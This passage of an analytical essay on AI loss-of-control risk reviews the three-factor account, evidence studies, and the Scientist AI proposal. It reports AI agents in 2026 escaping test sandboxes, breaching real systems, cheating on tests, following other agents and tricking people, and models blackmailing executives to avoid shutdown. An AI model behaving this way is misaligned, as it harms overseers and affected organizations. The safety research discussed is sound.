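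These totals aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because they cover a few thousand years and count a severe loss of human autonomy as failure to survive. But catastrophe still requires several things to go wrong together, as in Carlsmith's argument, so Soares's complaint about moderate guesses applies here too. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 percent, and that anyone who puts it much lower must be very confident in particular layers.

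Nobody can bring about a technical plateau, so people can only hope for that layer. The other three depend on people, and each has to last. A ban must hold even when governments are tempted to break it. AI that was indifferent to humans and left Earth would not protect anyone for long, because companies would go back to building systems they could use. Oversight has to work almost perfectly, since small risks add up. A 0.1 percent chance of fatal failure each year comes to about 63 percent over a thousand years.

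The layers may also fail together. Cappelen and colleagues say that each faces its own challenges, but acknowledge some overlap between alignment and oversight. AI systems in conflict with humans over resources are harder to align and control. Suppose alignment has a 50 percent chance of failing. If oversight also has a 50 percent chance of failing once alignment has failed, both fail 25 percent of the time. If whatever made alignment fail raises oversight's chance of failing to 90 percent, both fail 45 percent of the time.

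Strengthening one layer can weaken another. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues infer that safety advocates should prepare to use accidents to win support for a ban, and that this may be a reason to hold companies liable after an accident rather than license them beforehand. In a published reply, the philosopher Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who deliberately allowed accidents for this purpose would be using the victims as a mere means to protect others.

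Vredenburgh mainly criticizes the model for assuming a "decisive" risk, one abrupt event caused by agents with central control over the means of destruction. Drawing on work by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Vredenburgh argues that risk can also accumulate, as it does before a financial crisis. Banks gradually become fragile and dependent on one another, until a shock they could once have absorbed causes many of them to fail. Widespread use of AI could weaken political, economic and military systems in a similar way. A technical plateau would not remove this risk, because existing AI could continue to spread. Small accidents might not provoke a ban either, since a system can withstand shocks well until it reaches a tipping point.

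Cappelen and colleagues have a possible answer. They define a technical plateau as one that keeps AI too weak to destroy humanity, and they count large numbers of human-level systems as a threat. If today's AI could destroy humanity by accumulation, stopping at today's level would not qualify as a plateau. This keeps the definition consistent, but it makes a real plateau less likely and harder to recognize.

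If Vredenburgh is right, one layer may not be enough. Suppose each of the four layers has an independent 50 percent chance of holding. Humanity then has a 6 percent chance of not surviving if any one layer is enough, and a 31 percent chance if at least two must hold.

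## Three factors said to be needed for loss of control

Carlsmith divided one account of AI takeover into six premises. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues offer a shorter list. They examine three factors that "would need to be present" for loss of control:

- *Sufficient capabilities.* The systems are able to undermine human control.
- *Harmful propensity.* They are inclined to use those abilities in ways that lead to loss of control.
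- *Enabling deployment environment.* People deploy them where they have, or can gain, the access and opportunity to cause harm.

A few paragraphs later, Bengio and colleagues say the same three factors "would allow" loss of control. Under the first wording, each factor is necessary, while the second suggests only that the three together are sufficient.

### Which capabilities matter

Bengio and colleagues list abilities that could help a system escape control, including long-term planning, deception, persuasion, evading oversight and copying itself to other computers. They note that experts disagree about which combination would be enough. Some level of capability is necessary, but individual abilities have substitutes. For example, a system might gain access to a computer either by breaking in or by persuading the owner to grant access.

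In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues examined how good the evidence is for eight such properties. They collected 19 studies. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the property it was meant to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. They settled differences by majority vote and combined the ratings into a judgment of each property.

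| Property | Studies | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralization (learning a wrong goal that fits the training) | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how developers reward a model) | 2 | Weakly plausible |
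| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (using knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |

Some studies count toward more than one property. "Weakly plausible" means the evidence mostly supports the property but has serious limitations, and it is not an estimate of probability. None of the eight properties was rated "highly plausible", and the only study given the strongest rating found evidence *against* situational awareness.

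The main weakness in the evidence is that the experiments were artificial. No study scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues suspect this limit is partly unavoidable, because responsible researchers can't test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions. Uuk and colleagues also selected studies partly for how influential they were, which probably favored striking positive results. The models in the studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the ratings are a poor guide to what current models can do.

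The judgment on situational awareness is especially sensitive to scoring. It becomes "highly implausible" with stricter scoring and could become "weakly plausible" with more generous scoring. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify tests as tests. Uuk and colleagues doubt that this is conclusive evidence of situational awareness, since a model may have memorized the public tests it recognizes.

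Uuk and colleagues also leave unclear how the eight properties relate to the harm. They call the properties "necessary" for loss of control in the summary and methods section, but in the introduction they list them as properties that "contribute" to it. If all eight were necessary, evidence against situational awareness would be evidence against loss of control as a whole, and developers could prevent loss of control by eliminating any one property.

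But at least two items on the list are alternatives to each other. Reward hacking starts with a reward that developers specified badly, while goal misgeneralization can happen even if they specified it correctly. Either could leave a model with a goal that nobody intended. A system that had taken over its developer's own data center might not need to replicate elsewhere, either. It is therefore safer to say that these properties "contribute" to loss of control. Uuk and colleagues don't model how the properties combine, so we can't determine from their ratings which ones a developer would have to remove.

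### Where a harmful propensity could come from

Researchers worry most about misalignment, a system's tendency to act in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

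People can also give a system the harmful propensity by telling it to undermine human control. Bengio and colleagues suggest that they might do this out of malice, because they think humans should have less control over AI, or because they have become emotionally attached to a system and want to free it. Nobody knows how common these motives are. The result is misuse if the person stays in charge of the system, but it becomes loss of control if they deliberately give up that control or find that they can't stop the system either.

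Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, add malfunction. They describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough resources, access, permissions and capabilities to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment, but it could also be a "pure malfunction" in a system whose goals are fine. With human direction added, the fault tree looks like this:

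Loss of control = state of vulnerability and (misalignment or human direction or malfunction)

Solving alignment would remove only one of the three inputs to the OR gate, and even a small yearly risk from malfunctions would add up over decades. Stix and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that society is very unlikely to avoid such a threat forever. They recommend keeping the state of vulnerability in permanent suspension through testing, monitoring, limits on what systems can do, and emergency plans.

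Uuk and colleagues, by contrast, consider alignment sufficient for control, and by alignment they mean that a system "robustly" pursues what its developers want. If "robustly" includes never malfunctioning dangerously, they are right by definition, but alignment would then require much more than giving the system the right goals.

How much malfunctions matter also depends on how severe the harm has to be. Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. A system that is merely broken doesn't resist repair, so a malfunction seems more likely to cause the bounded kind. Misalignment may be closer to necessary for the strict kind. But a malfunction in a system that controlled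 powerful weapons could do irreversible harm before anyone could repair it.

### Deployment context, access and permissions

Bengio and colleagues divide the deployment environment into three parts. Criticality is the importance of the systems an AI interacts with, such as a power grid or a bank. Access covers the channels through which the AI can affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are the actions it is allowed to take, such as running code or making payments. An AI system with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources or copy a model's weights elsewhere, opportunities that a customer service chatbot doesn't have.

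Stix and colleagues concentrate on this factor because researchers still understand too little about capabilities and propensities. An organization can limit what a system can access without knowing its propensities. They advise organizations to ask whether a task requires each tool, grant the fewest permissions the task needs, and check whether a failure could spread to connected systems.

The organization that deploys a system usually decides what it can access, so it is clear who could take these measures. But each organization controls only its own systems, and it has reasons to grant them more access, because an agent that has to ask permission is slower and less useful. Bengio and colleagues warn that competition may push organizations to cut back on safeguards that take time or money.

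Access also has substitutes. If people don't grant it, a capable system might take it or talk somebody into providing it, so the more capable a system is, the less its access depends on what people meant to give it. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a crude attempt at manipulation in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, where agents took unauthorized actions that included trying to trick a person into running malicious code.

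### When access replaces intelligence

The substitution also works in the other direction, because a system with enough access may not need much intelligence to do great harm. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, a paper from November, expresses this as a sum:

impact = IKC + KC + C

I stands for intelligence, K for knowledge and C for control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Luuk uses "control" to mean the actions that a system is able and allowed to take, which includes both access and permissions. In the IKC route, a system discovers something new and acts on it. In the KC route, it follows ready-made know-how, which takes little intelligence. C alone is the effect of great power without much understanding. Luuk compares it to rulers of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state and did enormous harm.

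The sum equals C × (IK + K + 1). Setting intelligence to zero leaves KC + C, and setting both intelligence and knowledge to zero still leaves C. Only setting control to zero brings the total to zero, so control is the only factor necessary for all three routes. This follows from Luuk's assumptions rather than from data, and Luuk calls the sum an accounting device rather than a calibrated law. An AI system with no control would be useless, so in practice people can only limit its control.

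Luuk then lists six conditions for a *fast* catastrophe, where "fast" means anything from minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It either has the knowledge that a catastrophe requires or lacks it.
3. If it lacks the knowledge, it acquires it quickly.
4. It quickly converts the knowledge into catastrophic control.
5. Knowledge and control together make it able to cause the catastrophe.
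6. It quickly uses that ability for catastrophic ends.

The chain is sufficient for a fast catastrophe but not necessary. Luuk notes that a catastrophe could also happen more slowly or by accident, for instance if an experiment set off a runaway process, so breaking a link would close only this pathway. Luuk most favors targeting the fourth link, which organizations could slow down by requiring independent approval for dangerous actions.

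To test the argument, Luuk simulated agents that search for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis at a time. In the simulation, intelligence is the chance that an agent picks the best available hypothesis rather than a random one. This chance is 10 percent for a "regular" agent and 90 percent for a "superintelligent" one, and testing takes the same time for both.

This design limits how much intelligence can help. If useful hypotheses are so rare that random picks almost never succeed, the superintelligent agent succeeds on about 90 percent of its tests and the regular agent on about 10 percent, a ninefold advantage. If half of all random picks succeed, their success rates are 95 and 55 percent, and the advantage shrinks to a factor of about 1.7.

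Luuk ran each scenario 100 times. In the four hardest, the agents started with a tenth of the knowledge, and useless hypotheses outnumbered potentially useful ones nine to one. Physical tests took 100 times as long as digital ones. In some scenarios, the agent had to wait for approval at ten points.

| Scenario | Time, regular agent | Time, superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no added useless hypotheses | 22 | 12 | 1.8 times |
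| Digital, no approvals | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no approvals | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Luuk concludes that approvals slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. In the digital scenario, approvals made the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the regular agent 1.6 times as long. But they added less time in absolute terms for the superintelligent agent (41 units) than for the regular agent (56 units). The superintelligent agent's percentage slowdown was larger mainly because it was so fast without approvals. Even with them, it finished almost three times as fast as the regular agent.

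The same results could support limiting intelligence. Replacing the superintelligent agent with a regular one in the digital scenario lengthened the search 8.6-fold, more than the approvals did. Luuk recognizes this objection and replies that if an AI system improves itself quickly, nobody will be able to reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, limits on control and knowledge will also have time to work. Luuk also argues that limiting intelligence would make the system less useful and leave the other two routes to harm open. This is a reasonable case for not relying on intelligence limits alone, but it doesn't show that they are the weaker measure when developers impose them before building the system.

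Two of the simulation's assumptions especially help Luuk's argument. The first is that the time per test never falls, although a superintelligent system might invent instruments that make later tests much faster. Luuk replies that developing such instruments also takes time, but acknowledges that the simulation leaves out the later savings. The second is that the agents can't get around the approvals, however intelligent they are. Luuk writes that if every complex system had a flaw that a superintelligence could exploit, limits on control would ultimately be futile and only alignment would remain. Luuk doesn't think superintelligence implies this, because a superintelligence would still have to find a suitable flaw and use it before people responded.

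### The incidents of 2026

Some agents have already got around the limits that developers set for them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models escaped an isolated environment during cybersecurity tests in July. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

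Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations in six runs, which the company groups into three incidents.

| Factor | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Present | Present, though basic techniques were enough |
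| Harmful propensity | Present, including cheating and unauthorized communication | Unclear: no sign of a model pursuing its own goal, but one model continued after recognizing that its target was real |
| Enabling environment | Present: reduced safeguards, though OpenAI had tried to block internet access | Present: reduced safeguards, and internet access open by mistake |

All three factors were present in OpenAI's case, yet the company regained control. Having all three to some degree is therefore not enough for loss of control. A system that people could never stop would presumably need more capability, a stronger propensity or more access than these models had. Even so, OpenAI's decisive alert came on July 19, eleven days after the agents had regained internet access.

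OpenAI's later tests suggest that better safeguards would have made a large difference. When researchers gave a model the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses, its tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The monitoring system OpenAI was using by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although OpenAI had hindsight by then. The absence of these safeguards may have been necessary *post factum* for the breach, in Mackie's sense.

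The hundredfold drop also means the three factors aren't independent. The same model can have a much stronger harmful propensity in one environment than in another, so nobody can measure its propensity once and multiply it by the chance of a bad environment.

Other AI agents can also influence a model's propensity. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part in the intrusion. Another reasoned that the action it was considering was unauthorized, but went ahead after a second agent told it to. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of the four patterns of misalignment behind the incident. The list of possible triggers should therefore also include direction by an AI system.

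Most of the agents were trying to cheat on a test rather than gain power. But some stopped working on their own tasks and began to gather credentials and access that could help the group. This resembles Carlsmith's prediction that systems will seek power because it helps with almost any goal.

The Anthropic incidents are a better test of whether misalignment is necessary. The company had instructed its models to break into a fictional target and told them they had no internet access, but the connection was open and the models broke into real systems. For most of each run, they treated those systems as part of the exercise. An instruction to attack, a false belief about the target and an open connection were enough to cause the intrusions.

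Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it was judging its own models and was still discussing an outside review with METR at the time. Opus 4.7, the oldest model involved, continued in all four of its runs after recognizing that the system was real, while the newest model stopped once it recognized this. Three incidents aren't a controlled comparison, but situational awareness limited the harm in the newest model's case. It may therefore be a mistake to remove situational awareness just because it appears on lists of what a system needs to escape control.

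The incidents also made some of what Bengio and colleagues wrote in February out of date. They reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but failed on longer tasks and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. They concluded that systems at the time could not combine the necessary abilities in the real world. Five months later, OpenAI's agents kept up an intrusion for days, divided the work among themselves and found new ways through after staff had closed the old ones. In August, OpenAI wrote that its models were reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control". It also expected models from other developers, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

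There is less evidence that models can survive a determined effort to shut them down. Anthropic found no case of a model copying itself out of the test environment, and OpenAI stopped the tests and isolated the model responsible. In February, according to Bengio and colleagues, models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. One Claude model in the later incidents also failed to meet a registration requirement, but it found another service that didn't have one. Like incomplete screening of DNA orders, a check that only some providers impose is a weak barrier because it can be avoided by using a different provider.

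Regulators may now make safeguards during testing less voluntary. The European Union was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic in early December and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The companies could face fines of up to 3 percent of their yearly sales.

### Losing control without a harmful propensity

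Bengio and colleagues apply their three factors only to active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and not to passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer direct it. Uuk and colleagues also exclude passive pathways, and Stix and colleagues leave out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because it is so uncertain. So none of these accounts of what loss of control requires covers every pathway to it.

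In the passive case, people delegate decisions to AI because it performs well and because competitors are doing the same. The decisions gradually become too complex or too numerous for anyone to oversee. For example, if a company's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and 20 employees each review 100, people check 20 percent of the decisions. If the AI's workload grows tenfold and the staff stays the same, that share falls to 2 percent. The system hasn't deceived anyone or resisted correction, and it may be doing exactly what its developers intended.

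This pathway does not require harmful propensity, so neither alignment nor building AI without agency would necessarily close it. It does require a system capable enough for people to depend on, but the system doesn't need to be able to evade monitors or copy itself.

Accumulating risks of the kind Vredenburgh describes are even harder to fit into the three factors, because they may not appear in any single system. A regulator could examine 50 AI systems one at a time and find that none was very capable, had a harmful propensity or was in a critical position. But if the 50 hospitals, banks and power companies using those systems all ran them through the same cloud provider, one failure could still disrupt all of them at once. To find that risk, the regulator would also have to examine how the systems were connected.

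Limits on permissions can also help against passive pathways, because people are less likely to become dependent on an AI for decisions it has no authority to make. But there may be no incident that prompts anyone to impose them. An organization that keeps its employees trained and able to overrule the AI pays for this every year, while competitors that don't do this save money until something goes wrong.

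## Building capable AI without agency

Most proposals to prevent loss of control would limit what AI systems can do or give them better goals. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, wants to build systems with no goals at all. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, named the design "Scientist AI", after an idealized scientist who tries to understand the world rather than change it. Their argument has two premises:

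1. To cause loss of control, an AI system needs intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others).
2. A system that only explains and predicts can be highly intelligent without preferring any outcome, and with very few ways to act.

If both are true, such a system could be more capable than any person and still be safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls this an "architectural" bet, because it relies on using growing capability to improve the system's explanations rather than to give it more freedom to act.

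All three properties come in degrees. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A weather model trained only for accuracy doesn't prefer sun to rain, but arbitrarily giving rain twice as much weight in training would introduce a slight preference.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues write that an AI system needs all three properties to pose the dangers they describe, much like the three factors in the *International AI Safety Report*. But they also say that removing one would mitigate "most categories of loss-of-control risk", which implies that agency is necessary for the pathways they have in mind but not for every pathway to loss of control. Their design eliminates goals and, as a precaution, also restricts affordances.

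### How a Scientist AI would work

The 2025 design has two parts. A *world model* generates causal theories that could explain the available data, and gives more weight to theories that are simpler or fit the data well. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. An *inference machine* then answers questions with probabilities, averaging over the theories.

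Suppose one theory, with a weight of 70 percent, gives a new drug a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm, and a second, with a weight of 30 percent, gives it a 40 percent chance. The inference machine would output 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 40, or about 13 percent. A system that used only the most likely theory would output 1 percent, and might approve a dangerous drug.

The design also separates what people say from what is true. Ordinary language models learn to reproduce human writing, including its lies and mistakes. A Scientist AI would treat a Flat Earth Society web page as evidence that the society made a claim and judge separately whether the claim is true. It could also work out which experiment would best distinguish between competing theories and leave people to carry it out.

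Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA was donating computing resources to train and evaluate core components. In September, The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported that Canada and Germany had provided CAN$300 million. In November, Be Giant still described the system as under construction.

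LawZero has also published a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It focuses on one component, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. The paper lists requirements for preparing the Predictor's training data but doesn't provide a finished method, and it leaves testing to future work. The argument therefore applies to a design, and nobody yet knows how well a full-scale version would predict.

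### Could goals arise from learning to predict?

Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that today's models pick up goals in two ways. They first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for getting results. LawZero's full design avoids both, partly by training the Predictor from scratch instead of starting with an existing language model. But LawZero's short-term plan is to adapt an existing model, so the version that could be ready soonest would lack some of the protection.

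Prediction can also create goals. A system rewarded for long-term accuracy could do well by making the world more predictable. Or suppose a widely trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, so customers withdraw their money and the bank fails. A forecast that the bank would survive might also have come true, so the system has some power over the outcome if it can choose which forecast to make.

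Bengio, Richardson and colleagues respond with consequence-invariant training. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers never reward it or choose between versions of it based on what happens after people use its predictions. It can still forecast the consequences of actions, including the publication of its own forecasts. If several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, a separate program chooses between them using rules that people can inspect.

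Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *R* × *C*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous systems among untrained Predictors with similar training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous system would be at most one in a million.

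They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and a disaster requires 100 wrong approvals for each of 100 users. If 1 percent of possible Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

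Real errors may not be independent. A tendency to underestimate harms that build up slowly could produce most of the wrong approvals at once, and it might be fairly common. The proof doesn't assume independence, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors would be less rare if training barely penalized the errors that matter. They also say neither *R* nor *C* can be computed directly in practice. Testers could show *R* is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that *R* is small.

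The second premise is therefore plausible but unproven. The design removes the two known sources of goals in current models, which is a good reason to expect a less goal-directed system. The proof is less reassuring because it depends on two numbers that nobody has measured.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Even if the Predictor has no goals, someone can use it to pursue their own goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly asks the Predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and includes the results in its next question. Programs of this general kind are already common, and include Artex and the other attack tools of autumn 2026. A Predictor that returned only probabilities would need something else to suggest possible actions, but another AI model could do that.

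The resulting agent could seek power even if its user had a harmless goal. Suppose a user wants a computing job finished by Friday and asks the Predictor how likely each plan is to succeed. The ordinary plan has an 80 percent chance, which rises to 95 percent if the program also stops administrators from shutting the job down. A program that always chooses the plan most likely to succeed will stop the administrators. The system as a whole then resists shutdown, even though the Predictor's answers were honest and it has no preference about the result.

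Bengio, Cohen and colleagues recognize that asking for plans could bring these dangers back. They propose having another copy of the Scientist AI check each answer and withhold any that is too likely to cause harm. The 2026 version puts all agency in a separate program whose goals and rules people can inspect. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a program proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts its effects.

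This arrangement moves agency rather than removing it. An inspector can read a goal written in a program much more easily than one hidden among a model's learned weights. But the protection depends on who controls the program, because anyone who obtained the Predictor's weights could write their own program without the safety check. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues exclude both deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on the Predictor from their safety argument.

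### People who supply the goals themselves

*Paths to failure*, by O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues, describes "man-machine-systems", such as a company or a state, in which people provide the goals and strategic awareness while AI provides superhuman skill at something like hacking. People could therefore supply two of the properties in Carlsmith's premises, planning and strategic awareness, without automating them. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, also had no goals of its own.

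People slow such a system down because they need time to read answers and make decisions, so a small team can direct far fewer operations than an automated agent could. A large team is more likely to include someone who refuses to take part or reports the plan. But these limits would not necessarily stop a well-organized group, and a state has plenty of people. The Scientist AI's skill at designing experiments would also be useful to a weapons program. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list weapons design and election propaganda among the possible misuses, and say that technical measures alone can't prevent them.

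O'Connell and colleagues expect these partnerships to be unstable because, as the AI improves, the people will rely on it for more decisions until they are only nominally in charge. A commenter on their post adds that it would probably be easy to train a model to predict what the human members would do, and that the model could then replace them. A group that began by misusing a predictor could therefore end up running an agent.

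### One safe system among many agents

Removing agency from one system may make that system safe, but whether it makes the world safe depends on what other developers build, and so far the leading ones are building agents. Bengio describes "agentic training", in which models learn to complete tasks by using software tools and interacting with people, as one of three standard kinds of reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic built the agents that broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026.

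Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn that commercial and military competition favors more autonomous systems, and they cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion. They hope governments will find it easier to restrict dangerous agents if a safer system offers many of the same benefits.

That hope is most realistic for scientific research, where customers often want an answer and can act on it themselves. It is less realistic for customers who want an AI to write software or run a business. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that the whole system doesn't have to be passive, because a separate program could search databases or run simulations for the Predictor. But the system becomes more like the agents it was supposed to replace as that program does more work without human approval.

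Their other answer is to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail on agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the chance is too high. This could make other developers' systems safer even if those developers keep building agents.

Suppose ten developers each run an independent 5 percent risk of catastrophe, and a guardrail would prevent four out of five catastrophes that an agent would otherwise cause.

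| What the ten developers do | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All build agents without the guardrail | 40% |
| One builds a perfectly safe Scientist AI, and nine build agents | 37% |
| All build agents, and five use the guardrail | 26% |
| All build agents and use the guardrail | 10% |

With these invented numbers, replacing one agent with a Scientist AI barely changes the total risk, even if the Scientist AI works perfectly. An imperfect guardrail that every developer uses cuts the risk by about three quarters. The strongest argument for the proposal may therefore be that it could help control agents, not that it would replace them.

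It would be hard to build an effective guardrail and to get developers to adopt it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues say it must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero or someone else would have to keep up with the leading companies. Developers would also have to accept its cost and the actions it blocks. It is still unclear how well a guardrail would work against an agent that hides its goals.

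Even Bengio, Cohen and colleagues write that a safe superintelligent agent may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue one, and they want to use the Scientist AI to find out whether anyone can build a safe one. If the world does need one, avoiding agency would give people time and better research tools, but they couldn't avoid it permanently.

### Catastrophes without an agent

Some pathways would remain even if nobody built an AI agent. O'Connell and colleagues include accidents in which the AI is neither misaligned nor out of control, such as a failed experiment with self-replicating machines. A Scientist AI might give an honest but wrong answer about such an experiment because it lacked the relevant data. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues exclude uncoordinated mistakes of this kind from their argument.

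*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* presents several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction without any one person, organization or machine causing it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz praises a paper in which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that even gradual improvements in AI could be dangerous without any coordinated power-seeking. The three-factor account leaves out this passive loss of control.

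A trustworthy predictor could even make that kind of loss more likely, because people have little reason to keep checking advice that is almost always right. The system might forecast this accurately if asked, but people would still have to act on the warning.

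## Experiments that removed one cause of misbehavior in AI models

Researchers can test narrow claims about why today's models misbehave, though nobody can yet test whether a full-scale Scientist AI would be safe. They find a setting where a model does something harmful, remove one factor, keep everything else the same and run the test again. If the harm stops, the factor was necessary in that setting. If the harm continues, it was not necessary, though it may still have contributed. To test whether a factor is sufficient, researchers can add it to a setting where the model otherwise behaves well.

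Models don't act the same way in every run, so researchers compare rates of misbehavior. If removing a factor cuts blackmail from 90 to 30 percent of runs, the factor was a cause but not a necessary one. Even a rate of zero doesn't prove that a factor was necessary, because the test may be too small to catch rare misbehavior. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 runs has a 99 percent chance of showing no misbehavior in a 100-run test, but would misbehave about 100 times in a million uses.

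The choice of scenario can also bias the result. Models often behave well in the first draft of a scenario, so researchers rewrite it until the models misbehave. The final version's high rate of misbehavior may be partly due to luck or quirks of wording, in which case almost any further change would lower it. Someone who then removed a threat from the scenario could wrongly conclude that the threat had caused the misbehavior. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Propensity Inference*, a study from Britain's AI Security Institute, by adjusting their scenarios on random combinations of factors, not just the combination they expected to cause the most misbehavior.

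### Goal conflicts and threats of replacement

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models as email assistants at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model also has an assigned goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicts with the company's new direction. The planned shutdown and the goal conflict are both possible motives for blackmail, and the researchers removed them one at a time.

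Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment*, a public version of the test, lists the original rates for Claude Opus 4 and those from a later rerun that tested each condition ten times.

| Motives present | Harm measured | Original rate | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict and threat of replacement | Blackmail | 96% | 90% |
| Threat only | Blackmail | 86% | 80% |
| Goal conflict only | Leaking confidential documents | 57% | 100% |

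Blackmail remained common without the goal conflict. In one version, the researchers told models that their replacement had the same goals, and some still blackmailed the executive. VentureBeat reports that all 16 models leaked documents at least some of the time when they had a goal conflict but faced no threat. So neither the goal conflict nor the threat was necessary for harm, and either alone was enough to cause it in many runs.

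We can't tell from these rates which motive was stronger, because the last row measures a different harm. The rerun's result for that row also differs from the original's. If the true rate were 57 percent, ten leaks in ten runs would happen only about once in 280 attempts, so the two tests probably differed in some other way.

Removing the goal conflict lowered the blackmail rate only from 96 to 86 percent, but the conflict could still have been important, since either motive alone may have been enough to cause the blackmail.

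*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* reports a different result from the same blackmail test on seven smaller models. Google's Gemma 3 12B blackmailed the executive in 28 percent of runs with both motives present, and in none when the researchers removed either one. With only a goal conflict, 90 percent of its responses discussed using the affair, but none used it for blackmail. Both motives were therefore necessary for Gemma's blackmail, while the goal conflict was not necessary for Claude Opus 4's. A safeguard that removed only the goal conflict would have stopped Gemma's blackmail but mostly failed to stop the stronger model's.

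Järviniemi and colleagues tested a wider range of causes. They varied 12 factors independently in 11 simulated settings, so some versions had a goal conflict, some a threat, and some both or neither. They collected 628,653 responses from 23 models. Most of the misconduct was milder than blackmail, such as hiding a message from a chief executive. Having a goal or a goal conflict made misconduct more likely in 92 percent of the cases where it clearly changed a model's behavior in a given setting. Threats had less consistent effects.

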